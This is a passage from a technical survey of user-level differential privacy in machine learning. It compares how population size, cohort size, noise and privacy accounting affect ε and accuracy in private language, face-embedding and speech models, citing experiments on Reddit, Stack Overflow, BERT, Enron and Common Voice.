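| 342,477 | 342,477 | 23.97 | 9.4 |
| 1 million | 9,560 | 0.67 | 8.1 |
| 1 million | 17,100 | 1.20 | 3.7 |

For the actual population, the ceiling on z is 0.00007 × 342,477, or about 24. Even if every user takes part in every round, ε is 9.4. A footnote in the same paper gives 10.16, as does Sander and colleagues' formula, because the two calculations convert to ε differently. With the cohort of 100, z is so low that sampling gives almost no protection, and ε is in the millions even though the model receives the same noise.

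If the same model had the 6,736 contributors of the audiobook corpus, z could not exceed 0.47, and ε would be about 4,000 if everyone participated in every round. Reaching ε = 2 would take about 1.6 million people. These figures depend on the accuracy target. For a target of 23%, the model tolerated five times as much noise, which lowers ε as much as having five times as many people, because s and N enter the formula only as a product.

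A developer rarely needs the whole population in every round. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide to private training, enlarging the cohort at a fixed ε helps little beyond about N√(ε/T) people. For the Stack Overflow model at ε = 10, that is about 27,000 people, where z is already close to 2. *Not all noise is accounted equally* (2021) likewise recommends raising the sampling rate and the noise multiplier together. A small cohort adds a lot of random variation of its own, which makes training noisier without lowering ε.

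A fixed cohort size also limits how far the noise can fall. Sander and colleagues found that ε surges when z drops below about 0.5, at every sampling rate they tested. The noise on the average therefore cannot fall much below 0.5C/B, even with a very large population. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* reports the same pattern from privacy calculations alone. If the cohort stays fixed, adding people to the population eventually reduces the noise by a negligible amount, but increasing the cohort and the population together keeps reducing it.

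### The first large test: 763,430 Reddit users

McMahan and colleagues (2018) ran the first large experiment with user-level privacy. Their dataset came from the public Reddit posts of the 763,430 users who had written at least 1,600 tokens (roughly, words). They kept exactly 1,600 tokens from each user, about 1.2 billion in total. The model was a recurrent neural network that predicts the next word from a dictionary of 10,000. With 1.35 million parameters, it was small enough for a phone keyboard.

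They first measured how much noise the model could tolerate. With cohorts of 100 and a clipping norm of 20, a noise multiplier of 1 puts noise of 0.2 on each parameter, which destroyed accuracy. The model tolerated about 0.012 with only a small loss of accuracy. With a clipping norm of 15 and the same noise multiplier, noise of 0.012 requires a cohort of 1,250, and noise of 0.003 requires 5,000. Over all 1.35 million parameters, noise of 0.012 adds up to a vector of length 14, nearly as long as the largest update any person can send, and noise of 0.003 adds up to a vector of length 3.5.

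The results below are for 5,000 rounds and δ = 10⁻⁹:

| Noise on each parameter | Clipping norm | Cohort | Accuracy | ε with 763,430 people | ε with 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 17.62% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 0.003 | 15 | 5,000 | 17.49% | 4.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.006 | 10 | 1,667 | 17.04% | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.012 | 15 | 1,250 | 16.33% | 2.04 | 0.99 |

At ε = 4.63 the model lost 0.13 percentage points of accuracy. That is about one standard error for an accuracy measured on 75,122 test tokens, so the true loss may be zero. By comparison, training on a different corpus had lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The researchers also checked whether noise made the model favour very common words, and found little effect until there was enough noise to hurt accuracy generally.

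The guarantee of 4.63 is for a population and cohort that the researchers actually had. The guarantee of 1.15 is extrapolated on the assumption that another 99 million people join and accuracy stays the same.

### Why 130 times more people cut ε only fourfold

With a cohort of 5,000 users per round and 5,000 rounds, each of the 763,430 Reddit users takes part about 33 times on average. In a population of 100 million, the average falls to 0.25. The reported ε falls from 4.63 to 1.15, whereas it would fall to 0.035 if it were proportional to 1/N.

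Most of the gap comes from the calculation. McMahan and colleagues used the moments accountant, a method from 2016. It evaluates a bound with two terms for many values of a parameter α and keeps the smallest total:

ε = (privacy loss added up over all rounds, measured at α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

Adding people shrinks the first term. The second term contains neither N nor the number of rounds, and it falls only if α rises. But at z = 1, the first term grows very quickly once α passes roughly 2 · ln(1/q), a threshold that rises very slowly as q falls. For 100 million people, the best α is 19. At that α, the first term is almost zero and the second is 20.7/18, or 1.15, which is the entire reported ε. The second term also explains why ε for a billion people in the accountant's table is already 0.84 after one round and only 0.88 after a million rounds. The implementation tried values of α only up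 to about 32, so at δ = 10⁻⁹ it could not have produced an ε much below 0.65 for any population.

The true privacy loss is far smaller. For a single round with 100 million people and z = 1, the exact sampling formula (with an allowance for δ) gives an ε of about 0.003. A tighter calculation for all 5,000 rounds gives an ε below 0.1. So the extra 99 million people improve the guarantee by a factor of at least 40, and the reported improvement is only fourfold mainly because the proof is loose.

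Newer accountants remove much of this slack by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss. *How to DP-fy ML* compares an older accountant with a newer one for a million examples, batches of 5,000, z = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. After one pass over the data, the older accountant gives an ε of 1.2 and the newer one gives 0.59. After 100 passes, they give 4.95 and 4.62. Better accounting therefore helps most when ε is small, and it helps little when a dataset has too few people.

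Both kinds of accountant assume that the attacker sees the model after every round. A developer who releases only the final model may reveal less. Sander and colleagues note that researchers have proved this benefit only for convex models, a class that excludes neural networks.

### Estimating a large cohort with a small one

Training with 5,000 people in every round is expensive, and McMahan and colleagues did not do it for every setting they wanted to study. They relied on the observation that the model is affected by s, the noise on the average. A cohort of 100 with z = 0.02 produces the same s as a cohort of 5,000 with z = 1. The method has three steps:

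1. Train with a small cohort, adding the noise that a large cohort would have on its average.
2. Take the resulting accuracy as an estimate for the large cohort.
3. Run the accountant with the large cohort, its higher noise multiplier and the chosen population, without training anything.

The model from the first step has no meaningful privacy guarantee of its own. All the accuracies in the Reddit table, including the 17.49% paired with ε = 4.63, come from models trained with cohorts of about 100.

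To test the assumption, McMahan and colleagues trained two models with C = 15 and noise of 0.012, using cohorts of 100 for one and 1,250 for the other. The accuracy curves were almost identical throughout training. The run with the larger cohorts had a real privacy guarantee of ε = 1.97 after 3,000 rounds.

This is good evidence for a 12.5-fold increase in the cohort at one noise level. The 17.49% figure depends on a 50-fold increase at a quarter of that noise, where other effects of cohort size would be easier to see. Both cohorts in the check also came from the same 763,430 people, so it could not test the effect of population growth. More people of the same kind should not make the model worse, but a service that grows to 100 million users will probably add people who write differently, and a model that serves them all may tolerate less noise.

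Kairouz and colleagues repeated the cohort check on Stack Overflow with 100 and 1,000 users per round, raising z tenfold for the larger cohort to keep the noise the same. Accuracy rose from 24.73% to 25.19%, so the estimate from the small cohort was slightly low.

On ImageNet, Sander and colleagues found an error in the other direction. When they held the noise and the number of steps constant, accuracy fell steadily as the batch grew. The effect was small on CIFAR-10. They suspect that the natural randomness of small batches helps training, as it does without privacy. A small-batch experiment can therefore overestimate the large run's accuracy, and *How to DP-fy ML* asks developers to report such cases. The scaling-laws study later tested the assumption for language models, and speech researchers have relied on it to calculate guarantees for far more speakers than their corpora contain.

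Sander and colleagues used the method differently from McMahan and colleagues. They searched for good training settings with batches of 128 images instead of 16,384, which cut the computation 128-fold. A search that would have taken four days on 32 processors took less than a day on one. They then trained the final model with its full batch of 32,768 and measured its accuracy directly, at 39.2% with ε = 8. The shortcut only had to find good settings because they had enough data for the full run. A developer with data from too few people cannot do that final run.

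### The price in computation

McMahan and colleagues trained a model without privacy that reached 17.5% accuracy after 4,120 rounds with 100 people per round, or 412,000 individual updates. Their main private run needed 4,980 rounds with 5,000 people per round, or 24.9 million updates, about 60 times as many. They suggest starting from a model trained on public text to reduce this computation.

Extra rounds also weaken the privacy guarantee. In a variant of the method that makes smaller changes per round and needs more rounds, ε rose from 3.81 after 3,000 rounds to 8.92 after 20,000, with the same 763,430 people and a cohort of 5,000.

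Large cohorts help mainly because they let the developer use more computation. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) held both ε and the number of passes over the data constant, so a larger batch meant fewer steps. With the step size adjusted in proportion, the total noise added to the model stayed the same, and the training curves for different batch sizes were nearly identical.

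### Training without secret sampling

Amplification by sampling requires a random draw that the attacker does not know. Many developers instead shuffle the data and work through it in order, then report ε as if they had drawn each batch at random. *How to DP-fy ML* calls this practice common but inaccurate, and *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) found that the choice of sampling method can significantly change the privacy analysis. Random draws are harder when training on phones, because the server can use only the devices that are available.

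Without amplification, the accountant has to count every time a person takes part, which is about TB/N times. For the Reddit run with 763,430 people, that is 33 times at z = 1, and ε rises from 4.63 to about 53. With independent noise of a fixed size on the average, η becomes

η = C√T/(s√(2NB))

If the cohort size stays fixed, a small ε now falls only as 1/√N as people are added. If the cohort grows in proportion to the population, ε still falls as 1/N. When B = N, the cohort includes everyone, so the formula is the same as the one with sampling.

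Correlating the noise across rounds recovers some of the accuracy lost by training without secret sampling. The standard method, DP-SGD, adds independent noise in every round, so after T rounds the model contains T draws of noise. Kairouz and colleagues developed an alternative, DP-FTRL, which arranges the rounds as the leaves of a binary tree. Each node holds the sum of the updates below it, plus its own noise. The total of all updates up to any round is the sum of a few nodes, so after 1,000 rounds it contains at most 10 draws of noise instead of 1,000. Each update appears in about 10 nodes, so each node needs somewhat more noise, but much less noise builds up in the model.

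On Stack Overflow, with 342,477 users and a 24.5% accuracy target, DP-SGD could not get ε below 9.4 even with every user in every round. For the same target, DP-FTRL had a calculated ε of 9.8 with a cohort of 5,060 and 4.1 with a cohort of 16,300. The ceiling z ≤ sN/C still holds for DP-FTRL, but the tolerated s is about 21 times higher.

A larger population still helped. With a million users, DP-FTRL reached an ε of 7.6 with a cohort of 3,850 and 3.6 with a cohort of 10,300, so it gave better privacy with fewer people per round. With cohorts of 100, DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD with secret sampling at an ε of about 8 (20.2% against 18.3%) but less accurate at about 1.7 (16.5% against 17.1%).

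With correlated noise, the number of people matters because it affects how often each person returns and how long they stay away. In the first published version of their paper, Kairouz and colleagues overlooked that someone who takes part several times can affect the same node more than once, which made the privacy calculation wrong for some image experiments. They later corrected the theorem and the results.

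Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning*, designed the noise correlations for users who return on a fixed schedule. On Stack Overflow they used 1,000 users per round for 2,052 rounds, so each user took part six times, 342 rounds apart. At ε = 8.8 the model's accuracy was within 2%, in relative terms, of the non-private model's. They also estimated the result of having all users take part in every round, which would take 342 times as much computation, and found that their method came close to it.

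These methods reduce the noise and computation needed for a given population, but they cannot remove the dependence on N, because the lower bound of order √d/(Nε) on the hardest datasets still applies. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' schedule, with twice as many users, each would take part three times instead of six, with 684 rounds between appearances.

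## Language-model experiments that vary the number of people

Privacy accounting gives the noise needed for any population size, but only training runs can show how much a language model improves as that noise falls. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* estimates this improvement for populations from 100,000 to a billion people. Like most of the experiments below, it changes the number of people in the privacy calculation but keeps the training data the same, so it doesn't need text from a billion people.

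### One set of runs for every population

The researchers trained BERT models, which learn by filling in deleted words, in seven sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used the standard BERT corpus of about 3.3 billion words, cut or padded to sequences of 512 tokens, and counted each sequence as one person's entire contribution. They clipped each sequence's update to length 1 and tried 18 noise-batch ratios, from 2⁻⁶ (0.016) down to 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001), plus runs without noise. In every run, the computer processed 1,024 sequences per step (the physical batch), for up to 128,000 steps.

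The runs produced a grid of losses by model size, number of steps and noise. The researchers smoothed the grid so that loss always fell with more steps and rose with more noise, interpolated between the measured points, and used a fitted formula to extend the curves beyond 128,000 steps. *VaultGemma* (2025), which describes a later private language model, builds on this method but sets learning rates, estimates losses and fits the final scaling law differently.

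To estimate the result for a given population, the researchers fix N, ε and a computing budget. They list the combinations of model size, batch size and steps within that budget, and use a privacy accountant to calculate the noise each combination needs at δ = 10⁻⁸. They then look up the loss for each combination at that noise level and keep the lowest. McMahan and colleagues did the same for a few settings when they used a small cohort to estimate results for a large one.

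N therefore affects the estimated loss only through the noise. The estimate for 100,000 people comes from runs that saw up to 131 million sequences, so the model could not overfit to a small group. The researchers note that their setup best matches user-level privacy with a fixed number of people who each supply unlimited text. In the best setting for 100,000 people at ε = 4, each person takes part about 74 times, and the estimate assumes new text every time. It also assumes that one person's texts are as varied as texts by different people. Both assumptions probably make the estimates for small populations too optimistic.

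### Ten times as many people for a sixteenth of the ε

These are the lowest losses the study found, at the point where more computation stopped helping:

| People (N) | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

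The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct word. At ε = 4, a loss of 6.65 means the model typically gives the correct word a probability of about 1 in 770. That probability rises to 1 in 100 with a million people, 1 in 17 with ten million, 1 in 5 with 100 million, and 1 in 3.4 with a billion.

In the table, having ten times as many people allows a 16-fold lower ε at nearly the same loss. The loss is 4.63 with 100,000 people at ε = 64 and 4.62 with a million people at ε = 4. Similarly, it is 1.66 both with 10 million people at ε = 64 and with 100 million at ε = 4. The lower ε protects people much better, because an attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion that someone took part can become practically certain under ε = 64, but can reach at most 36% under ε = 4.

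The rate is a little lower at stricter settings. By interpolation in the table, having ten times as many people lowers ε to 1 from a value between 11 and 14.

Sander and colleagues' formula from the previous section gives almost the same rates without any reference to language. If the population falls to a tenth while the noise and the number of steps stay fixed, the formula raises an ε of 4 to 58 and an ε of 1 to 11. The best training settings are identical for 10 million people at ε = 64 and 100 million at ε = 4: 330 million parameters, 49,000 steps and a batch of 880,000. Because the settings are the same and the noise is nearly the same, the researchers look up nearly the same point in their grid for both cases, so the losses have to agree.

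The exchange rate thus follows from privacy accounting, and it should carry over to other kinds of model. It holds in practice only if the smaller population can supply enough text. In this example, each person takes part about 4,300 times in the population of 10 million, compared with 430 times in the population of 100 million.

How much an extra person improves the loss depends on the model. The researchers plotted loss against noise on logarithmic scales and got an S-shaped curve, which is flat when the noise is very large or very small and steep in between. At ε = 1, going from 100,000 people to a million lowers the loss by 1.39. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 2.16, and the two after that by 1.47 and 0.90. A developer with very few people may therefore see little benefit from recruiting more until the population passes some threshold.

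Whether a million people seem like enough depends on the model. With 763,430 Reddit users and ε = 4.63, McMahan and colleagues' small model lost almost no accuracy. In the BERT study, the loss with a million people at ε = 4 is 4.62, compared with about 1.2 for the best models. The Reddit model had less accuracy to lose, because even without privacy it predicted only 17.6% of next words correctly.

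### Why more computation stops helping

Without privacy, developers can usually lower the loss by spending more on computation. With N and ε fixed, the improvement levels off. At ε = 1, it does so at about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations for 100,000 people and 5.2 × 10²¹ for 100 million, which is 400,000 times as much. The table shows the best settings at ε = 4, with the last column worked out from the others:

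| People | Operations | Parameters | Steps | Batch | Times each person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 1,800 | 4,100 | 74 |
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 6,500 | 23,000 | 150 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 240 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 430 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 110,000 | 880,000 | 97 |

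A developer with more computing power can use a larger batch, which at first reduces the noise in the average gradient. But by Sander and colleagues' formula, enlarging the batch hardly reduces this noise once the noise multiplier is above about 2. *How to DP-fy ML* gives a rule of thumb that limits the batch size to about N√(ε/T), which is 4,700 for 100,000 people, 25,000 for a million, 190,000 for ten million and 900,000 for 100 million. The batch sizes in the table are close to this limit, except the one for a billion people.

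The developer could instead train for more steps, but each step then needs more noise. A larger model has a similar problem, because every added parameter gets its own noise. Past this point, only data from more people or a higher ε can lower the loss substantially.

This is why the best private models are small. With 10²² training operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while scaling laws for non-private training recommend about 10 billion. Even at ε = 1,000, a guarantee so weak that it rules out almost nothing an attacker might learn, the best ratio of training text to model size was closer to the ratio at ε = 1 than to the ratio without privacy.

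### Do the gains really stop near a billion people?

At ε = 4, going from 10 million people to 100 million lowers the loss by 1.15, but going from 100 million to a billion lowers it by only 0.43. The gains must eventually shrink, because once the noise is too small to affect training, reducing it further doesn't help. But the point at which they shrink here probably reflects the limits of the experiment.

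With a billion people, the best settings are nearly the same at all four values of ε: 330 million parameters, about 100,000 steps and about 10²³ operations. Raising ε from 4 to 64 lowers the loss by only 0.03, so noise no longer limits the model. A larger model might use the extra people better. The study lists seven model sizes but says its grid covers six, so it is unclear whether the grid included the 778-million-parameter model.

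The batch size is another reason to think the estimate is too pessimistic. By the rule of thumb, a billion people could support a batch of about 6 million at ε = 4, seven times the one in the table. The losses also all come from runs with batches of 1,024, so when noise hardly matters, the estimate is close to the loss of an ordinary model that has seen about 113 million sequences. A real run with batches of 880,000 would process 97 billion sequences and would probably do better. The researchers expected their fixed batch size to understate the benefit of large batches.

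So 1.23 is the lowest loss these runs could show at ε = 4, but it may not be the limit of what a billion people's data can achieve. At the other end of the table, the best model for 100,000 people at ε = 1 and ε = 4 is the smallest in the study, and a smaller one might have done better.

The researchers estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally would take about a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. That number of people is 1,300 times the population of the Reddit experiment. For comparison, they cite an ordinary scaling law under which a model of about 20 billion parameters needs about 2 billion examples. Their billion-parameter estimate is rough, since it extrapolates beyond the largest model they trained, and their own table recommends 330 million parameters for a billion people at both ε = 4 and ε = 16.

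### An unexplained effect of batch size

The grid relies on the assumption that models with equal noise on the averaged gradient reach about the same loss, whatever the batch size. The researchers tested this on their smallest model with physical batches of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192, at three noise levels, and averaged three runs for each.

Larger batches did slightly better at the lowest noise level, as expected, but smaller batches did better at the two higher levels. With a noise-batch ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, the final loss on a million training sequences was 3.59 for a batch of 128 and 4.06 for a batch of 8,192. The model filled in 43.6% of hidden words correctly with the smaller batch and 36.7% with the larger one. This noise level matters in practice because it lies between the levels that a training set of 10 million people would need at ε = 1 and at ε = 4.

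The researchers could not explain the result. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, and the effect remained. Models trained with small batches also did better on text they had already seen, so better generalisation does not explain it. A 335-million-parameter model showed the effect only at the highest noise level, so increasing model size weakens the effect but does not remove it. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test in separate software with a different type of language model. Sander and colleagues had seen something similar on ImageNet.

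How much this affects the accuracy of the loss table depends on the batch size at which the effect stops. The loss rose by only 0.09 as the batch size grew from 512 to 8,192, and the learning curves for 2,048 and 8,192 were very similar. Going from a million people to ten million changes the loss by about 1.8 at ε = 4, so an error of 0.1 would hardly matter. However, the best batches in the table contain up to 880,000 sequences, about a hundred times as many as the largest batch tested.

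Batch size also affects how much protection a given ε provides. The researchers fixed ε at 8 and δ at 10⁻⁸, then calculated how well an ideal attacker could tell whether someone's data was used in training. Some batch sizes gave the attacker a much larger advantage than others, with almost no difference in the model's loss. Two settings in the table with the same ε may therefore protect people to different degrees.

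The study covers only one model family, one corpus and one sequence length, and it trains every model from scratch. Most developers with private data would instead fine-tune a model already trained on public text.

### Fine-tuning by sampling examples or sampling people

The BERT study counted each sequence as one person, so it did not have to choose how to protect people who contribute many records. A developer fine-tuning with user-level privacy on such data can either sample individual records and add enough noise to cover all of one person's records, or use the usual four-step method, which samples people and clips each person's average gradient. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* at equal computation, measured by the number of examples processed per step.

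The experiments used a 350-million-parameter model and two datasets. The Stack Overflow dataset has 135.8 million examples from 342,477 users. The median user contributed 183 examples, and the largest contributor 194,200. CC-News has about 708,000 news articles from 8,759 websites, each counted as one user. The researchers first trained the model on public web text, after removing pages that overlapped with either dataset.

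Sampling people works well when each person's examples differ from one another. Suppose someone has 16 examples whose gradients all have length 1. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, their average has length 1/√16, or a quarter, so the developer can use a quarter of the clipping norm and add a quarter of the noise. If they all point the same way, the average still has length 1, so averaging doesn't reduce the noise.

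In that second case, sampling examples usually needs less noise, because a random batch seldom contains all 16 of a person's examples, whereas sampling people includes a person's whole contribution whenever they are drawn. Charles and colleagues proved a version of this result for a related measure of privacy and conjectured that it also holds for ε and δ.

On Stack Overflow, sampling people did at least as well as the other method in every setting, and its lead was largest at small ε and with large computing budgets. On CC-News, it did better in many settings but not all, and according to the paper it did best when ε was small or the computing budget was large. Ganesh and Charles, summarising the work a year later, agree about computation but list settings with "more privacy" among the exceptions on CC-News. This contradicts the paper, because a smaller ε means more privacy. In both accounts,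 private fine-tuning by either method beat the public model without fine-tuning.

Chua and colleagues made a similar comparison on the Enron emails with GPT-2, a 125-million-parameter model. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, so lower is better:

| ε | Sampling emails | Sampling senders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
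| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |

Sampling senders is better each time, but by 0.2 at most. Lowering ε from 8 to 1 worsens the result by about 5 points with either method. If the tradeoff found in the BERT study holds here, a developer would gain far more from a larger population than from switching methods.

Both teams went through their data in shuffled order and calculated ε as if they had drawn each batch at random. Values of ε calculated this way are good enough for comparing methods, but Charles and colleagues warn against reporting them as guarantees for real private data.

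### How many examples to keep from each person

When a developer samples examples, there must be enough noise to hide the data of the person who contributed the most. Without a limit on examples per person, that could be someone with 194,200 posts, even though most people have a few hundred at most, but a very low limit discards most of the data. Charles and colleagues found that limits of about 128 examples per user on Stack Overflow and 16 per website on CC-News worked well across computing budgets and values of ε. These limits are close to the medians of 183 and 16, so the researchers recommend setting the limit at the median.

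The median rule does not fit the Enron emails, where the median sender has 2 examples. Chua and colleagues tried limits of 2, 5 and 10 examples per person, and 2 was the worst at every private setting. At ε = 1 the best limit was 5, with a perplexity of 34.26 compared with 35.67 for 2. At ε = 8 the best was 10. A higher ε means less noise, so the developer can use more examples from each person. The median is probably a poor guide when half of the contributors have so few examples.

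When a developer samples people, extra examples per person add computation but do not raise the noise, so they should help, or at least do no harm. The question is how much, and the Enron results with sampled senders show a very large difference between private and ordinary training:

| Emails used per sender in each step | Without privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.87 | 30.12 | 34.37 |
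| 5 | 19.67 | 30.29 | 35.02 |
| 10 | 18.64 | 29.87 | 34.01 |

Going from 2 emails per sender to 10 lowers the perplexity by 18% without privacy but by only about 1% with it, because the noise is so large that a better estimate of each sender's style makes little difference. The paper describes the improvement as steady, although in both private columns 5 emails did slightly worse than 2.

Charles and colleagues studied the same question under a fixed computing budget. They asked whether a developer who can process a set number of examples per step should take many from a few people or a few from many. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, the best use of extra computation was to add people, with one example from each, until the cohort reached 512. It was worth taking a second example per person only after that. At every budget they tried, the best number of examples per person was at most a tenth of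 the cohort size. Earlier Stack Overflow experiments, designed for federated learning (training on data that stays on users' own devices), had used 256 examples from each of 1,000 users. Taking 64 from each of 4,096 users requires about the same computation and gave a lower loss.

They turned this into a procedure that needs no trial runs. The developer starts with a small cohort and one example per person, then estimates how much the noise would fall after doubling either number. A privacy accountant calculates the effect of doubling the cohort. To estimate the effect of doubling the examples, the developer measures how much shorter a typical person's average gradient becomes. The developer adopts whichever doubling lowers the noise more and repeats the process until the budget runs out. The resulting losses were close to the best they found by trying every combination.

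The theory of private averages predicts a larger benefit from extra examples if people's averages lie close together. Chua and colleagues tested a method that relies on this closeness, published by Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu in 2024. The method has the best proven error rate for a broad class of convex problems, but it adds less noise than ordinary clipping only if the typical distance between people's average gradients is below about a tenth of the clipping norm. In the emails Chua and colleagues used, the distance was about equal to the clipping norm, which is far too large for the method to help, at least with 50 or fewer records per person.

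### Fine-tuning results by number of people

Neither team varied the number of people in a controlled way, but Chua and colleagues used two datasets with very different numbers of contributors. The Enron emails have about 18,000 senders, while BookSum, a collection of book summaries, covers about 184 books. Raising ε from 0.5 to 8 improved perplexity from 35.08 to 28.32 on the Enron emails, but only from 27.43 to 27.02 on BookSum, where training without privacy reached 24.1. The small improvement on BookSum would be expected if the noise for 184 contributors drowned out nearly everything the model could learn. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number of contributors.

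Charles and colleagues varied the population, counted in websites, only in the privacy calculation and trained on the same articles each time. The CC-News training data contains 7,417 websites after they removed those with a single article. They fine-tuned at ε = 4 with the amount of noise required for 7,417 websites, then with the amounts for 74,170 and 741,700. Their main CC-News results also assume ten times as many websites as they had, so the ε values in those results are extrapolated to a larger dataset than the one they used.

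The loss fell as the assumed population grew, and it fell more for sampling examples than for sampling people. This is probably because one person's examples land in the same batch less often when the population is large. With the largest batch of 16,384 articles and 7,417 websites, a website with 16 articles in the pool would average two or more articles per batch, and the noise has to hide their combined effect. With 741,700 websites, it would average only a few hundredths of an article per batch, so two of its articles would rarely appear together.

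Extra computation helped more when training sampled people than when it sampled examples. A developer who samples people can use it for a larger cohort or for more examples per person, and can switch to one when the other stops helping. With sampled examples, the developer can only enlarge the batch. Developers with few contributors and a lot of computing power therefore have the strongest reason to sample people.

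### When the model grows with the number of people

All the language models above keep the same number of parameters when more people join. Xu, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy*, studied a task where the number of parameters changes as people join, and where adding people does not necessarily help.

An embedding model for faces turns each picture into a list of 128 numbers, and gives similar lists to pictures of the same person. During training, developers usually add an output layer with a separate row of 128 numbers for each person in the dataset, and train the network to identify the person in each picture. The main network in this study, ResNet-50, has 23.8 million parameters regardless of how many people are in the dataset. The output layer grows with the number of people, from 1.2 million parameters for 9,047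 people to 128 million for a million people and 1.28 billion for ten million.

Standard private training adds noise to all of these parameters. When the output layer makes up most of the model, the number of parameters (d) grows in proportion to N, so the privacy error, which is of order √d/(Nε), falls only as 1/√N. Even this rate is optimistic for the output layer itself. The network learns each person's row mainly from that person's own pictures, and the noise is large enough to hide any one person, so adding more people does not make the row easier to learn.

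Xu and colleagues solved this by keeping the output layer out of the noisy update. In each round, they divided the sampled people into groups of 32. Each group got a copy of the main network and a new, random output layer with rows for only its own members. After training both parts on the group's pictures, they discarded the output layer, clipped the change to the main network, and averaged it with the changes from the other groups before adding noise. Because the main network has a fixed size, a larger population reduces the noise per parameter as usual.

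The experiment used computer-generated faces of 9,047 identities, with 64 groups, or 2,048 people, per round. After ordinary training, the model recognised 75.6% of matching pairs while wrongly accepting 1 in 1,000 non-matching pairs. With noise, the new method and the standard one both reached 72.6% at the same error rate, but the new method did so with a third more noise. For a training set of ten million people, with 131,000 per round, the calculated ε was 3.9 for the new method and 5.6 for the standard one.

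Both guarantees are extrapolated to a population 1,100 times larger than the one in the experiment. The value of 5.6 is also too favourable to the standard method. With 9,047 people, the output layer is only about 5% as large as the main network, so the experiment hardly shows the problem the new method is meant to solve. With ten million people, the output layer would be more than 50 times as large as the main network, and the standard method would have to add noise to all of it.

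The new method also needed a smaller cohort (the people in each round) when the population was larger. To get ε below 10 with about the same accuracy, it needed a cohort of about 98,000 from a population of 3 million, but only about 57,000 from a population of 10 million.

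## Speech experiments in which each speaker counts as one person

Speech corpora contain a lot of audio from few people. The table compares the training portions of some widely used ones. The figures for Libriheavy come from its own paper, and the rest come from Pelikan and colleagues.

| Training set | Hours | Speakers | Average minutes per speaker | Minutes from the largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
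| Libriheavy, largest portion | 50,794 | 6,736 | 452 | Not given |
| Common Voice, English | 1,594 | 34,753 | 2.8 | 5,050 |
| LibriSpeech | 961 | 2,338 | 25 | 30 |
| Common Voice, German | 853 | 7,127 | 7.2 | 6,250 |
| Common Voice, French | 728 | 6,856 | 6.4 | 3,081 |

Libriheavy has 32 times as much audio as the English part of Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, but only a fifth as many speakers. Common Voice is therefore the larger corpus for speaker-level privacy. Clinical collections are much smaller than either. *Privacy-Enhancing Federated Child Speech Recognition Using Machine Learning* (Lin, 2026) used recordings of 377 children, 77 of whom have a developmental language disorder.

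LibriSpeech has at most half an hour of audio from each reader, but Common Voice has no such limit. Its most prolific English speaker supplied 84 hours, and its most prolific German speaker supplied 104 hours, an eighth of the German audio. The top 5% of English speakers supplied more than 64% of the English audio. Speaker-level clipping applies the same limit to the size of each speaker's contribution in each round.

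### Training on the speakers they had

Pelikan and colleagues, most of them at Apple, first trained a speech recogniser with 255 million parameters on 100 hours of LibriSpeech from 251 readers, without privacy protection. At that stage it got 61.2% of the words wrong on the English Common Voice test. They then tuned it on recordings from the 34,753 English Common Voice speakers in simulated federated learning, with each speaker as one user.

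Training ran for about 2,000 rounds, each with a cohort of 1,024 speakers. In each round, each speaker's copy of the model took ten training steps on that speaker's recordings, with about two minutes of audio per step. The researchers clipped the resulting change to the model and added noise before averaging the changes across speakers. Each speaker took part 59 times on average. Without noise, the word error rate (WER) fell to 19.1%, close to the 17.8% from ordinary training on the pooled recordings.

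The next table shows how noise, measured as the noise-batch ratio (z/B), affected the model's WER. Every WER comes from a model trained on the real speakers with a cohort of 1,024. The last three columns show a larger population and cohort for which Pelikan and colleagues calculated a single-digit ε at the same noise, with δ = 10⁻⁹.

| Noise-batch ratio | WER | ε with the 34,753 real speakers | Extrapolated population | Extrapolated cohort | Extrapolated ε |
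|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | No guarantee | – | – | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 20.4% | 120 million | 69.5 million | 204,800 | 7.2 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.7% | 11 million | 7.0 million | 204,800 | 4.5 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 26.5% | 2.6 million | 3.5 million | 102,400 | 4.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 28.2% | 1.1 million | 1.7 million | 51,200 | 6.5 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 30.6% | 350,000 | 1.7 million | 51,200 | 3.5 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 33.9% | 33,000 | 1.7 million | 51,200 | 1.6 |

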